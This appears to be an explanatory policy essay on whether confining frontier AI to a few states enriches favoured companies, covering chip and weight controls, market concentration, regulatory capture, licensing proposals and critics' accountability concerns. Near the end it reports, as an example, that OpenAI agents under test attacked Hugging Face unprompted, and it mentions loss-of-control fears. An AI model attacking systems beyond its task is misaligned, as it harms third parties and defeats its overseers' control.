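# Who Gains When Advanced AI Is Limited to a Few States: National Champion Companies, Their Profits and Their Accountability

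## What is restricted, who is left inside, and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Some people fear that such systems could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, or that their makers could lose control of them. Many of them want governments to limit who may build, run or use the systems. A restriction regime is a set of laws, export controls or agreements that sets such limits mainly by country, so that a few countries have frontier AI and the rest go without it or receive it on conditions.

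Companies rather than governments build nearly all frontier AI, so a regime that confines the technology to two or three countries in practice confines it to the companies that those countries license, protect or favour. The dispute is about whether this gives those companies money and power, and whether anyone can hold them to account.

### Four points of restriction

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. The developer then runs the weights on more chips and sells access to the model. A government can intervene at four points in this process.

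A state can restrict access to advanced AI by requiring companies to get a licence before they ship advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers. This limits the compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) available to them. The United States has done this to China since 2022. A rule of November 2026 extended the licence requirement to computing power rented out from data centres abroad, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

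A state can control a model's weights, the file that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model, by forbidding the developer to send it abroad or publish it. Some developers do publish their weights. Others can then run these open-weight models without the developer's permission, and nobody can recall the weights. The United States wrote an export control on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, declined to enforce it, and removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

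A government can control users' access to a finished model. Most customers never hold the weights; they send requests over the internet to a model in a data centre, and the developer can refuse them. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, then lifted the order within weeks.

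A state can also control who may train a model, by requiring a licence for training above a set amount of compute, much as it requires one to build a nuclear reactor. Governments have little practice with such controls, but proposals for a treaty to halt or ration the largest training runs depend on them.

Who gains depends partly on what a government restricts. Limits on training remove rivals, but limits on users' access can take customers away from the company the regime is supposed to favour. Chip controls slow foreign developers but also reduce the chipmaker's sales. A ban on publishing model weights most affects developers who give their models away, and the strongest of those are now Chinese.

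### Who builds frontier models

In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, believes that the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 were all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It also treats the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, because their models compete globally even though the laboratories have fewer chips. Tom's Hardware names five of these laboratories in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*: Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi.

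The gap between American and Chinese models had widened by late November 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores, so the index alone is weak evidence of a trend. Tom's Hardware puts the lag at up to nine months, compared with an estimate of three to six months in September.

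| Place | Frontier developers | Share of AI compute since 2022 | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | 72% | 50 |
| China | Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi | about 10% | 30 |
| Everywhere else | none of comparable standing | about 18% | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each |

The compute shares in the table come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and estimates of China's domestic production. The Chinese share is uncertain because it includes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's middle estimate made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. The model counts come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It counts "notable" models, a looser label than "frontier". Editors choose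 the models on the underlying list by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation, so a model can qualify without being close to the best.

The field is even narrower when counted by company. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together over two fifths of the total.

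The companies that build AI models often don't own the computers they use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents most of the compute it uses from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. People who say that "a few companies" would gain from restriction may mean the developers, the cloud companies that rent out the chips, or the firms that design and make the chips. These groups overlap (Google belongs to all of them), but extra profit for one often comes from higher costs for another.

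### Why the field was already narrow

Cost kept most would-be developers out before any government tried to. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A newcomer has to raise that kind of money before it has a product to sell, while established companies can draw on revenue from customers. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

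A newcomer with the money then has to find the chips. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that demand exceeds what manufacturers can make. Nvidia-designed chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all leading AI chips. Supply grows slowly because a new chip factory takes years to build. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) points to a great deal of capacity outside the top laboratories, which a rich enough entrant could in principle bid for. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's total.

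Europe is a rough test of how much these obstacles matter without export controls. Western European companies needed no American licence to buy Nvidia's chips, yet Europe produced two notable models in 2025, compared with 50 in the United States. Export controls can hardly explain that gap. Cost and chip supply can't explain all of it either, since Europe also differs in its investors, energy prices and regulation.

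Chinese developers face American controls as well as the same costs. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because of a shortage of advanced chips. Domestic production is a poor substitute so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes AI chips in China, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Competition among the few leading AI developers has been fierce. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, counted the developers offering the best quality available at a given price. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that their number rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically held its place for only a few months. The price of using a language model, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Even so, the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, and expects the risks to competition to grow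 as a few firms come to control chips, cloud services and models together. A restriction regime would start from a market in which a handful of companies compete hard on price and very few others can afford to join.

### Six terms

Both sides of the argument lean on a vocabulary that comes from older industries.

A national champion is a company that its home government favours or protects because it serves national aims. France, Germany, Britain and Spain lent Airbus money on easy terms for decades because they wanted a European maker of large airliners that could compete with Boeing.

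A licensed company is one that a state allows, by formal licence or settled official practice, to do what it forbids to others. For example, a mobile network with a spectrum licence may transmit on frequencies that the law closes to everyone else. A company can have a licence without being a national champion, as taxi owners do.

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what a company would earn if rivals could freely enter its market. New York City, for example, limited the number of yellow cabs to around 13,000, and the permit to run one sold for more than $1 million at its peak in the early 2010s, many times what the car was worth. Buyers paid for the right to face few competitors, and the price collapsed once Uber and other ride-hailing firms found a way around the limit.

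A regulatory moat is a rule that protects established companies by making it costly or impossible for others to enter the market. Between 1938 and 1978, an American airline needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval to fly between states, and the board approved no new major carrier in that time. A rule can be a moat even if it has a good purpose. Requiring drug companies to run large clinical trials protects patients, but it also protects the companies that can afford the trials.

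Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to regulate. The US Minerals Management Service collected royalties from oil companies and policed their offshore safety. In 2008 a government inspector general found that staff in its royalty office had taken gifts from the companies they dealt with. The government broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010.

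State–firm fusion means that a state and a company are so closely tied, through contracts, shares, staff or orders, that their acts are hard to tell apart. The Russian state, for example, owns a majority of the gas company Gazprom, and Dmitry Medvedev chaired its board while he was deputy prime minister. When Gazprom cut off gas to Ukraine in January 2006, outsiders could not easily say whether the reason was a price dispute or foreign policy.

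### Three separate claims

The complaint that restriction "hands AI to a few companies" combines three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The profit claim is that restriction raises the profits of a few companies. Testing it requires comparing their profits under restriction with what the same companies would earn without it, which is harder to observe than their profits today. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would earn 10 if anyone could enter its market, earns 16 because almost nobody can afford to, and would earn 20 if the law also kept out its remaining rivals. Its rent under restriction, meaning its profit above the open-market level, would be 10, but the restriction would account for only 4 of that. It would be wrong to attribute all 10 to the restriction, or to dismiss the 4 because the companies were rich anyway. Restriction could also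 lower a company's profits, if a government closed foreign markets to it without removing any of its competitors.

Critics who make the fusion claim expect restriction to merge those companies with the state. A government that decides who may train or sell frontier models has to inspect the companies, give their staff security clearances and set their terms of business, and it may come to rely on them for its own defence. Fried describes something closer to a contest, in which governments and AI companies each try to set the rules for access to the same systems. Both accounts are compatible with close contact, but they differ over whether one side ends up doing what the other wants, and which one.

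The accountability claim is that people in excluded countries have little influence over the companies or the states behind them, because they don't vote where the decisions are made. The OECD warns that countries with little AI capacity of their own can become exposed to a supplier's pricing power, service interruptions, selective access and export controls, while capturing only a small share of the profits from developing the technology.

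Any one of these claims can be true when the others are false. New York's taxi owners collected rent for decades without becoming part of the city government. A state-owned electricity company with prices fixed at cost has merged with the state almost completely but earns no rent. A hospital in Kenya that depends on an American model would have little recourse if the developer withdrew the model, even if that developer made no money and took no orders from Washington.

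The accountability claim can also fail on its own. Foreign governments have some power over any company that wants to sell in their countries. In 2023, for example, the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. A rich, well-connected AI company that sold into Europe would face similar pressure, but that pressure would weaken as its foreign sales shrank. Rules that barred it from selling abroad would remove most of the pressure.

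## The case that restriction hands advanced AI to a few companies

People who believe that restriction would hand frontier AI to a few companies agree on little else. They include a Republican antitrust official, investors who favour open-weight models, law professors who want stricter regulation of the industry, and critics in countries that restriction would exclude. Each makes part of a six-step argument.

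| Step | Does it follow by logic? | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A few states let companies build frontier AI, and other states go without | It is the starting assumption | Excluded states refuse to comply, or enforcement fails |
| Only a few companies in those states have the capital and security clearance to build | No, it needs evidence | Costs fall, or governments fund newcomers |
| Those companies help write the rules | No, it needs evidence | Officials resist, or the companies want different rules |
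| The rules keep foreign rivals out | Yes, from the starting assumption | Foreign companies move to a permitted state |
| Foreign users must accept the terms on offer | No, it needs evidence | Permitted companies compete for them, or users turn to older open-weight models |
| Foreign users can neither vote on the rules nor easily sue | Voting yes, because they are not citizens; suing needs evidence | Their governments bargain for them, or courts hear their claims |

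There is strong evidence, including Anthropic's spending on compute, that few companies could afford to build advanced AI. The point about security clearance is a forecast, but a plausible one, because a government that treats a technology as dangerous will want to know who handles it.

The claim that foreign users must accept whatever the companies offer is weaker. Developers now compete hard on price, and a customer in Brazil benefits from that as much as one in Texas. That benefit would last if a regime left the permitted companies free to compete abroad, but it would shrink if their home governments decided which foreigners they could serve. Such an arrangement would somewhat resemble the chartered companies that European states once gave trading monopolies overseas. Foreign users could still run the open-weight models already published, but those models would fall behind as the licensed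 ones improved.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

The expectation that companies will shape regulation in their favor owes much to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many earlier economists had assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public, and had treated rules that raised prices as mistakes. Stigler proposed that such rules worked as intended.

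Stigler started from the fact that a state, unlike a company, can force people to pay or to stop what they are doing. An industry can ask the state to use that power to subsidise it, limit new competitors, fix prices or hold back rival products. He remarked that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage bread. He thought an industry would usually rather have limits on new competitors than cash, because cash attracts newcomers who then share it.

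Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. The customers who lose out rarely resist, because each loses so little. If a rule costs 100 million people $5 a year each and the money goes to five companies, each company gains $100 million a year. The companies will hire lobbyists to keep the rule, but few customers will spend an afternoon finding out why they pay $5 more.

Stigler tested the idea on American truck weight limits, which varied widely from state to state in the early 1930s. Farmers used trucks, while railways lost freight to them. He found looser limits in states where farmers had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer and so lost less business to trucks, and where roads were better. The first two results fit his theory well. The third fits the older view just as well, because heavy trucks damage weak roads.

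For a company that sells access to a closed AI model, open-weight models are a substitute and cheap electricity is a complement. Stigler's theory predicts that such a company will favour limits on publishing weights. It also predicts that a restriction regime will meet less resistance than an ordinary domestic rule, because many of the people who would lose from it would live abroad and, unlike the truck owners and railway customers in Stigler's examples, could not vote. Their governments could retaliate, however, which the theory leaves out.

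Stigler mostly wrote as if an industry wanted one thing, but chipmakers, closed developers and open-weight developers want different rules. Later work on capture is also more cautious than his thesis. In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the Berkeley economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguishes a broad sense of capture, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, from a narrow sense, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency meant to control it. AI developers plainly seek influence of the broad kind. Narrow capture would need an agency with power over who may build frontier AI, and governments have little experience with such agencies.

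Companies can also lobby against rules that would give them a moat by keeping out competitors. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and found that they mainly worried companies would use their influence to get weak rules, skewed rules or none at all. Heavy lobbying is therefore poor evidence for the moat claim unless we know what the lobbyists asked for.

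### Ferguson's moat claim

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and for an exemption from the antitrust laws, which normally stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, responded a few days later at Georgetown University. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes another remark from the event: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

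Ferguson objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, a narrower claim than the one people often attribute to him. He gave it as a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic directly, and did not call every safety warning a moat. He also said nothing about excluded countries. By 7 October, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, was crediting the phrase to the whole administration.

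Regulation that keeps newcomers out still leaves the established companies free to undercut one another. If they may also agree to hold back, customers have no competing supplier to turn to. Without the barrier to entry, a newcomer could undercut them all despite such an agreement. Nobody has shown that a safety exemption would spread to agreements on prices or output, and Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig, however, describes the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators as a bid for a broad exemption.

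Ferguson had sounded more relaxed a month earlier. At a conference in Aspen he called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw more danger in chips, power and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze the developers. He also said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling.

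If cost already keeps newcomers out, a legal barrier adds little. If costs are falling, a barrier could do real harm, but then it is less true that only a few companies can afford to build advanced AI. These two claims about cost can both be true if they apply to different competitors. The cost of building the very best model has risen steeply, while the cost of matching a model from some months ago has fallen. A legal barrier would then matter mainly by removing the followers, whose cheaper models limit what the leaders can charge.

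So far the companies have not got what they asked for. An official who answers a request for an exemption with public suspicion is hardly a captured regulator, which counts against Stigler's theory. Rules that companies write for themselves raise a separate concern. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, thinks self-regulation by big technology companies has already failed. She was responding to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September.

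### Open-weight models and excluded countries

Defenders of open-weight models think safety rules threaten those models in particular. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a column for the conservative outlet The Blaze, argues that such models let small American businesses innovate "without paying tribute to a handful of Silicon Valley gatekeepers". Wilcox accuses Anthropic of a years-long campaign to tilt the rules in its favour. He notes that Amodei has lobbied the Commerce Department and testified to Congress for limits on chip exports to China, and that Anthropic has hired former national security and White House officials. This is good evidence that Anthropic wanted the limits and had access to the people who set them, but it doesn't show that this access changed the rules or that Anthropic acted for profit.

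Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, makes a more careful case in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He accepts that many people in the industry sincerely hold their safety views, but he describes OpenAI and Anthropic as commercially vulnerable because they spend huge sums on models that cheaper alternatives could soon match. According to a Mozilla report from September 2026, the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. OpenAI has reportedly backed a bill in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips and equipment. Von Thun's argument establishes a conflict of interest, but it is weaker when the gap between models is wider. China's lag has grown since then, which would make the commercial threat less pressing.

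The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, as saying that the rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too, but a regime confined to the United States and China would shut out companies like his.

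China made a similar complaint in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, where it objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. It was partly defending its own interests, since American chip controls target China. Under a regime it designed with the United States, however, China would belong to the exclusive group.

Critics in excluded countries who call such a regime "technological apartheid" are adapting a phrase from the dispute over nuclear weapons. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, attacked a system that accepted the arsenals of five states and condemned everyone else's. The treaty behind that system counted a state as a nuclear power only if it had tested a weapon before 1967. The critics say that restricting AI by country would be just as arbitrary, because a careful laboratory in Lagos would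 be denied the technology while a careless one in California could keep its licence. This objection is about fairness, so it would apply even if the licensed companies made no profit from the restriction.

### Motive and gain

The strong version of this view is that companies seek restriction because they want the profit. The weak version is that restriction would enrich them whatever their motives. Wilcox holds the strong version, and Ferguson leans towards it. Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that Ferguson cast doubt on the companies' sincerity. Goble (2026) states the weak version in a newsletter essay, *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*: "A real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist."

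There is some evidence that the fears are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The request for an antitrust exemption, which Ferguson found suspicious, could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that the leading laboratories needed no waiver to discuss safety, which makes the request look like cover for something else. But Mondaq distinguishes sharing information about threats, which antitrust law already tolerates, from agreeing to slow development, which may break it, so someone who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have reason to ask for an exemption.

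This evidence applies only to the strong version. A company's profit depends on its costs, customers and rivals, none of which change with its chief executive's beliefs. The imaginary developer described earlier would earn the same 20 under restriction even if the people running it were terrified of what they were building.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic example of how a sincerely supported restriction can enrich others. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for a day, and they would have gained whether or not the Baptists were sincere. The investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent defender of open models, applied the story to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting chief executives who stood to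 profit from regulation as the bootleggers. In AI, though, the same person can be both, fearing the technology while owning shares in a company that restriction would protect.

The weak version still needs separate evidence that restriction raises profits. Proof of bad motives wouldn't show this, because companies sometimes lobby for rules that end up hurting them.

Someone who thinks the companies invented or inflated the danger for profit has reason to oppose the restriction altogether, while someone who thinks the danger is real and the profit a side effect can accept the restriction and ask for conditions, such as limits on prices or guaranteed access for foreign customers. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman accept that an oligopoly controls the technology beneath AI applications. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they call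 for more regulation because they expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought afterwards.

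## The case that a few supervised companies are the lesser danger

Defenders of restriction can agree with critics that it raises the chosen companies' profits and still support it. They think frontier AI would be more dangerous if held by dozens of companies and governments than by a few that inspectors can watch, and they accept the extra profits in exchange for safety. They disagree among themselves about which danger matters most and whether private companies should hold the technology.

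### Why fewer builders might be safer

Training a frontier model is relatively easy for inspectors to find because it takes a large building full of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods that exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He thinks governments could start a register of the best chips with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

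This is a good argument for having few sites, but a weaker one for having few developers. Ten rival developers could rent space in the same inspected data centre, and the inspector's job would hardly change.

Theft is another worry, because a trained model is easy to move. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with extinction risk from AI, writes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a laptop's drive. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy of a model is gone.

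Suppose, with invented figures, that each company holding such weights has a 5% chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 64% with twenty companies and 23% with five. If each of the twenty cut its risk to 1%, the chance would fall to 18%, so better security helps as well as having fewer companies. Belfield reported that in 2024 none of the leading companies could be expected to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. He doubted they would adopt the strictest measures, such as intrusive vetting and windowless workrooms, unless governments required and helped all of them to do it. A government could give that help more easily to five companies than to fifty.

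Competition also gives developers a reason to skimp on testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks more acute, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce them. Dave Karpf, who doesn't want Amodei setting the pace, agrees about the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls the current contest among a handful of unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

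However, having only a handful of companies doesn't by itself stop a race. It helps mainly because five companies can agree to slow down, and check that everyone has done so, more easily than fifty can. They can also agree on prices more easily, which is a reason to be wary of an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse".

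Finally, when a model does harm, a government needs someone it can order to stop, and with an open-weight model there may be nobody. Belfield would apply the same idea to hardware by recording who holds each advanced chip, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if it goes missing.

Holding a company responsible also requires someone independent to check on it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as an employee. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much money at stake has a reason to keep its client happy, although so do the accountants who audit ordinary companies.

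### What the proposals ask of the companies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws on the methods used to control weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and rogue states. Under their plan, governments would track high-end chips, and developers would guard their models' weights and limit what users could do with the models.

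The great powers would keep frontier AI, and each would threaten to sabotage the others' projects to deter them from taking a decisive lead. The leading companies would stay in business with heavier security duties but fewer potential competitors, since the controls that keep chips from terrorists can also keep them from start-ups in untrusted countries. Wang later went to run Meta's AI laboratory, so at least one author now works for a company that would keep its access.

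In his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Winter and Bullock (2026) summarise it in *Radical Optionality*, Amodei proposed that a "coalition of democracies" control the supply of what AI developers need and share out the gains in a way meant to spread democracy. In a January 2026 essay, according to Semafor, he argued that democracies must move faster than autocracies.

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic has agreed to do so whatever the others decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would also seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation, including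 speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

The Decoder reports that he had already called in June for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this with the way the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft. A company that needs the agency's approval to release a model is, in effect, a licensed company.

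Amodei answers the charge that he is seeking power for his own company largely by pointing to Anthropic's record, writing that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also believes that a leading company can do more than a trailing one to move others towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This reasoning treats Anthropic's commercial success as a safety measure, so it also serves the company's commercial interests. He expects a coordinated slowdown to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

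Amodei would exempt smaller companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. Lawfare notes that some startups dispute whether such exemptions, which depend on annual revenue, spare them the burden. An exemption also does little for a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier, because the company would lose it as it succeeded.

Barnett goes further than either proposal, because he wants governments to be able to stop everyone, including the leading companies, from training models above a set amount of compute. If they chose to do so, all participating states would enforce the ban with no licensed exceptions, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let people get around it. Companies could still run their existing models, so today's leaders would keep a product to sell, but rivals could narrow the gap by training up to the limit.

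Barnett treats company power mainly as an obstacle to restraint. He thinks the people who run AI companies tend to be those who believe most in AI's benefits, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from continuing to develop it. He expects them to lobby against restraint, possibly using their own AI systems to sway the public. If he is right, the few supervised companies would be among the best-funded opponents of their own supervision. Yet he also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power instead, which would enrich the large cloud companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

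### Licensed companies or one public project

Belfield's paper describes both a licensing scheme and a public project, so the two can be compared. The licensing scheme starts with domestic rules that require companies to notify the government before their largest training runs and may eventually require its approval. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would set common standards and monitor compliance. A treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would then bar exports of the best chips to countries that fall short. Private companies would still build the models under these measures.

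His last proposal is a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied governments share the cost of an aircraft built by the American company Lockheed Martin. The partnership would build its own computing cluster, train frontier models on it and, if that went well, absorb the remaining private projects. Other companies could still legally train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it, so everyone else would get them a generation late.

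Belfield ranks three kinds of project (private, purely American and allied) on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race, the American project first on security, and the private project first on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, and he notes that specialists have reached no consensus.

| | Licensed private companies | One US-led partnership |
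|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the profit | Each company's shareholders, subject to tax and licence conditions | Companies and investors, on terms agreed with the governments |
| Who decides what to train and release | Company managers, subject to a regulator's veto | Mainly the US government; allies and companies can object or leave |
| What foreign customers face | Several sellers, if their licences allow exports | One source, perhaps through a licensed seller in each member state |
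| The abuse to fear most | Companies weaken the regulator or collude | A government turns the system on rivals or its own citizens |

The companies would still profit under the public project. Belfield thinks nationalising them would cost trillions of dollars or provoke long legal fights, and that they will join willingly only if they can profit. The project would change control more than profits. Allies would probably have a right to be consulted but no vote, and their main leverage would be the threat to withdraw their money, chips and researchers. Countries outside the alliance would lack even that leverage, though Belfield sees a fairness argument for sharing the benefits with them.

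He admits that the partnership would be "an additional concentration: from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". But he argues that power is already heavily concentrated, and that if costs keep rising, only a tiny number of organisations will train frontier models whatever governments do.

That answer is only partly convincing. A company that leads because others can't afford to compete can lose its position when someone finds a cheaper method. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its acclaimed R1. A project with first claim on every new chip would be much safer from such surprises. Customers who can now bargain with four competing suppliers would have only one. Belfield asks for strong oversight by Congress and the courts, but that would mostly protect Americans.

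### What the defenders have to prove

The defenders must show that a regime prevents more danger than it creates through the power it confers. The reduction in danger may be much smaller than the danger itself. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 5% without restriction and 4% with it. The regime then lowers the risk by one percentage point, and it is worth having only if it adds less than that to the risk of other harms of similar size, such as a government or company using its monopoly to seize lasting power. Nobody can estimate any of these figures well.

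Limiting advanced AI to a few companies reduces some dangers more than others. Keeping a model from most people directly helps prevent terrorists or criminals from misusing it. Excluding other developers does much less to prevent the remaining ones from losing control of their own systems, because they are the ones building the most capable systems.

Amodei's main example is of the latter kind. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents undergoing a test attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He acknowledges that this attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. These incidents are good evidence that the leading companies need supervision, but not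 that they should be free of competitors.

The defenders must also show that no rule that concentrates power less would prevent the same harm. Winter and Bullock propose reports to government, independent audits, whistleblower protection and security standards as alternatives. They oppose a licensing system that would allow only AI already proven safe, and they think the risk of concentrated power should seriously limit how much authority governments receive. By their account, an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Under their approach, governments would learn from such reports and bring in tougher rules if the danger became clear.

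Barnett's paper contains the best reply to this. He doubts that the danger will become clear in time, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and nobody can prove afterwards that all copies have been destroyed. On that view, a government that waits for a bad report is too late to prevent the model from existing. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that premature rules are hard to undo. The two sides disagree about whether a warning would come early enough to act on, and there is little evidence either way.

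Any limit based on compute also gets harder to maintain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years at the slow end, and less than one at the fast end. Regulators would have to let the limit lapse or monitor ever smaller users, and a regime that began with a few giant companies could end up restricting universities and small businesses.

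Licensing does not require a fixed number of companies, either. Governments could license any developer that met the security standard and trained its models in an inspected data centre. Defenders of a closed list would then have to explain why governments should still refuse a foreign laboratory that passed every test.

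## The case that the companies are not the real winners

Critics of restriction and most of its defenders assume that the companies inside the regime will become richer and stronger. Some writers doubt this because they expect governments to take control of the companies, and others because they expect competitors to erode the profits. These objections rest on different evidence, and either could be right without the other.

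### The licence as a leash

ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), an unsigned essay from a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, argues that the state is capturing the AI industry, the reverse of regulatory capture. The same general-purpose model can help a hospital with diagnoses and an army with choosing targets, so civilian and military AI are not technically separate. A company that wants to stay out of some kinds of military work can exclude them only by contract, and a government that thinks the technology decides wars will not accept such a clause.

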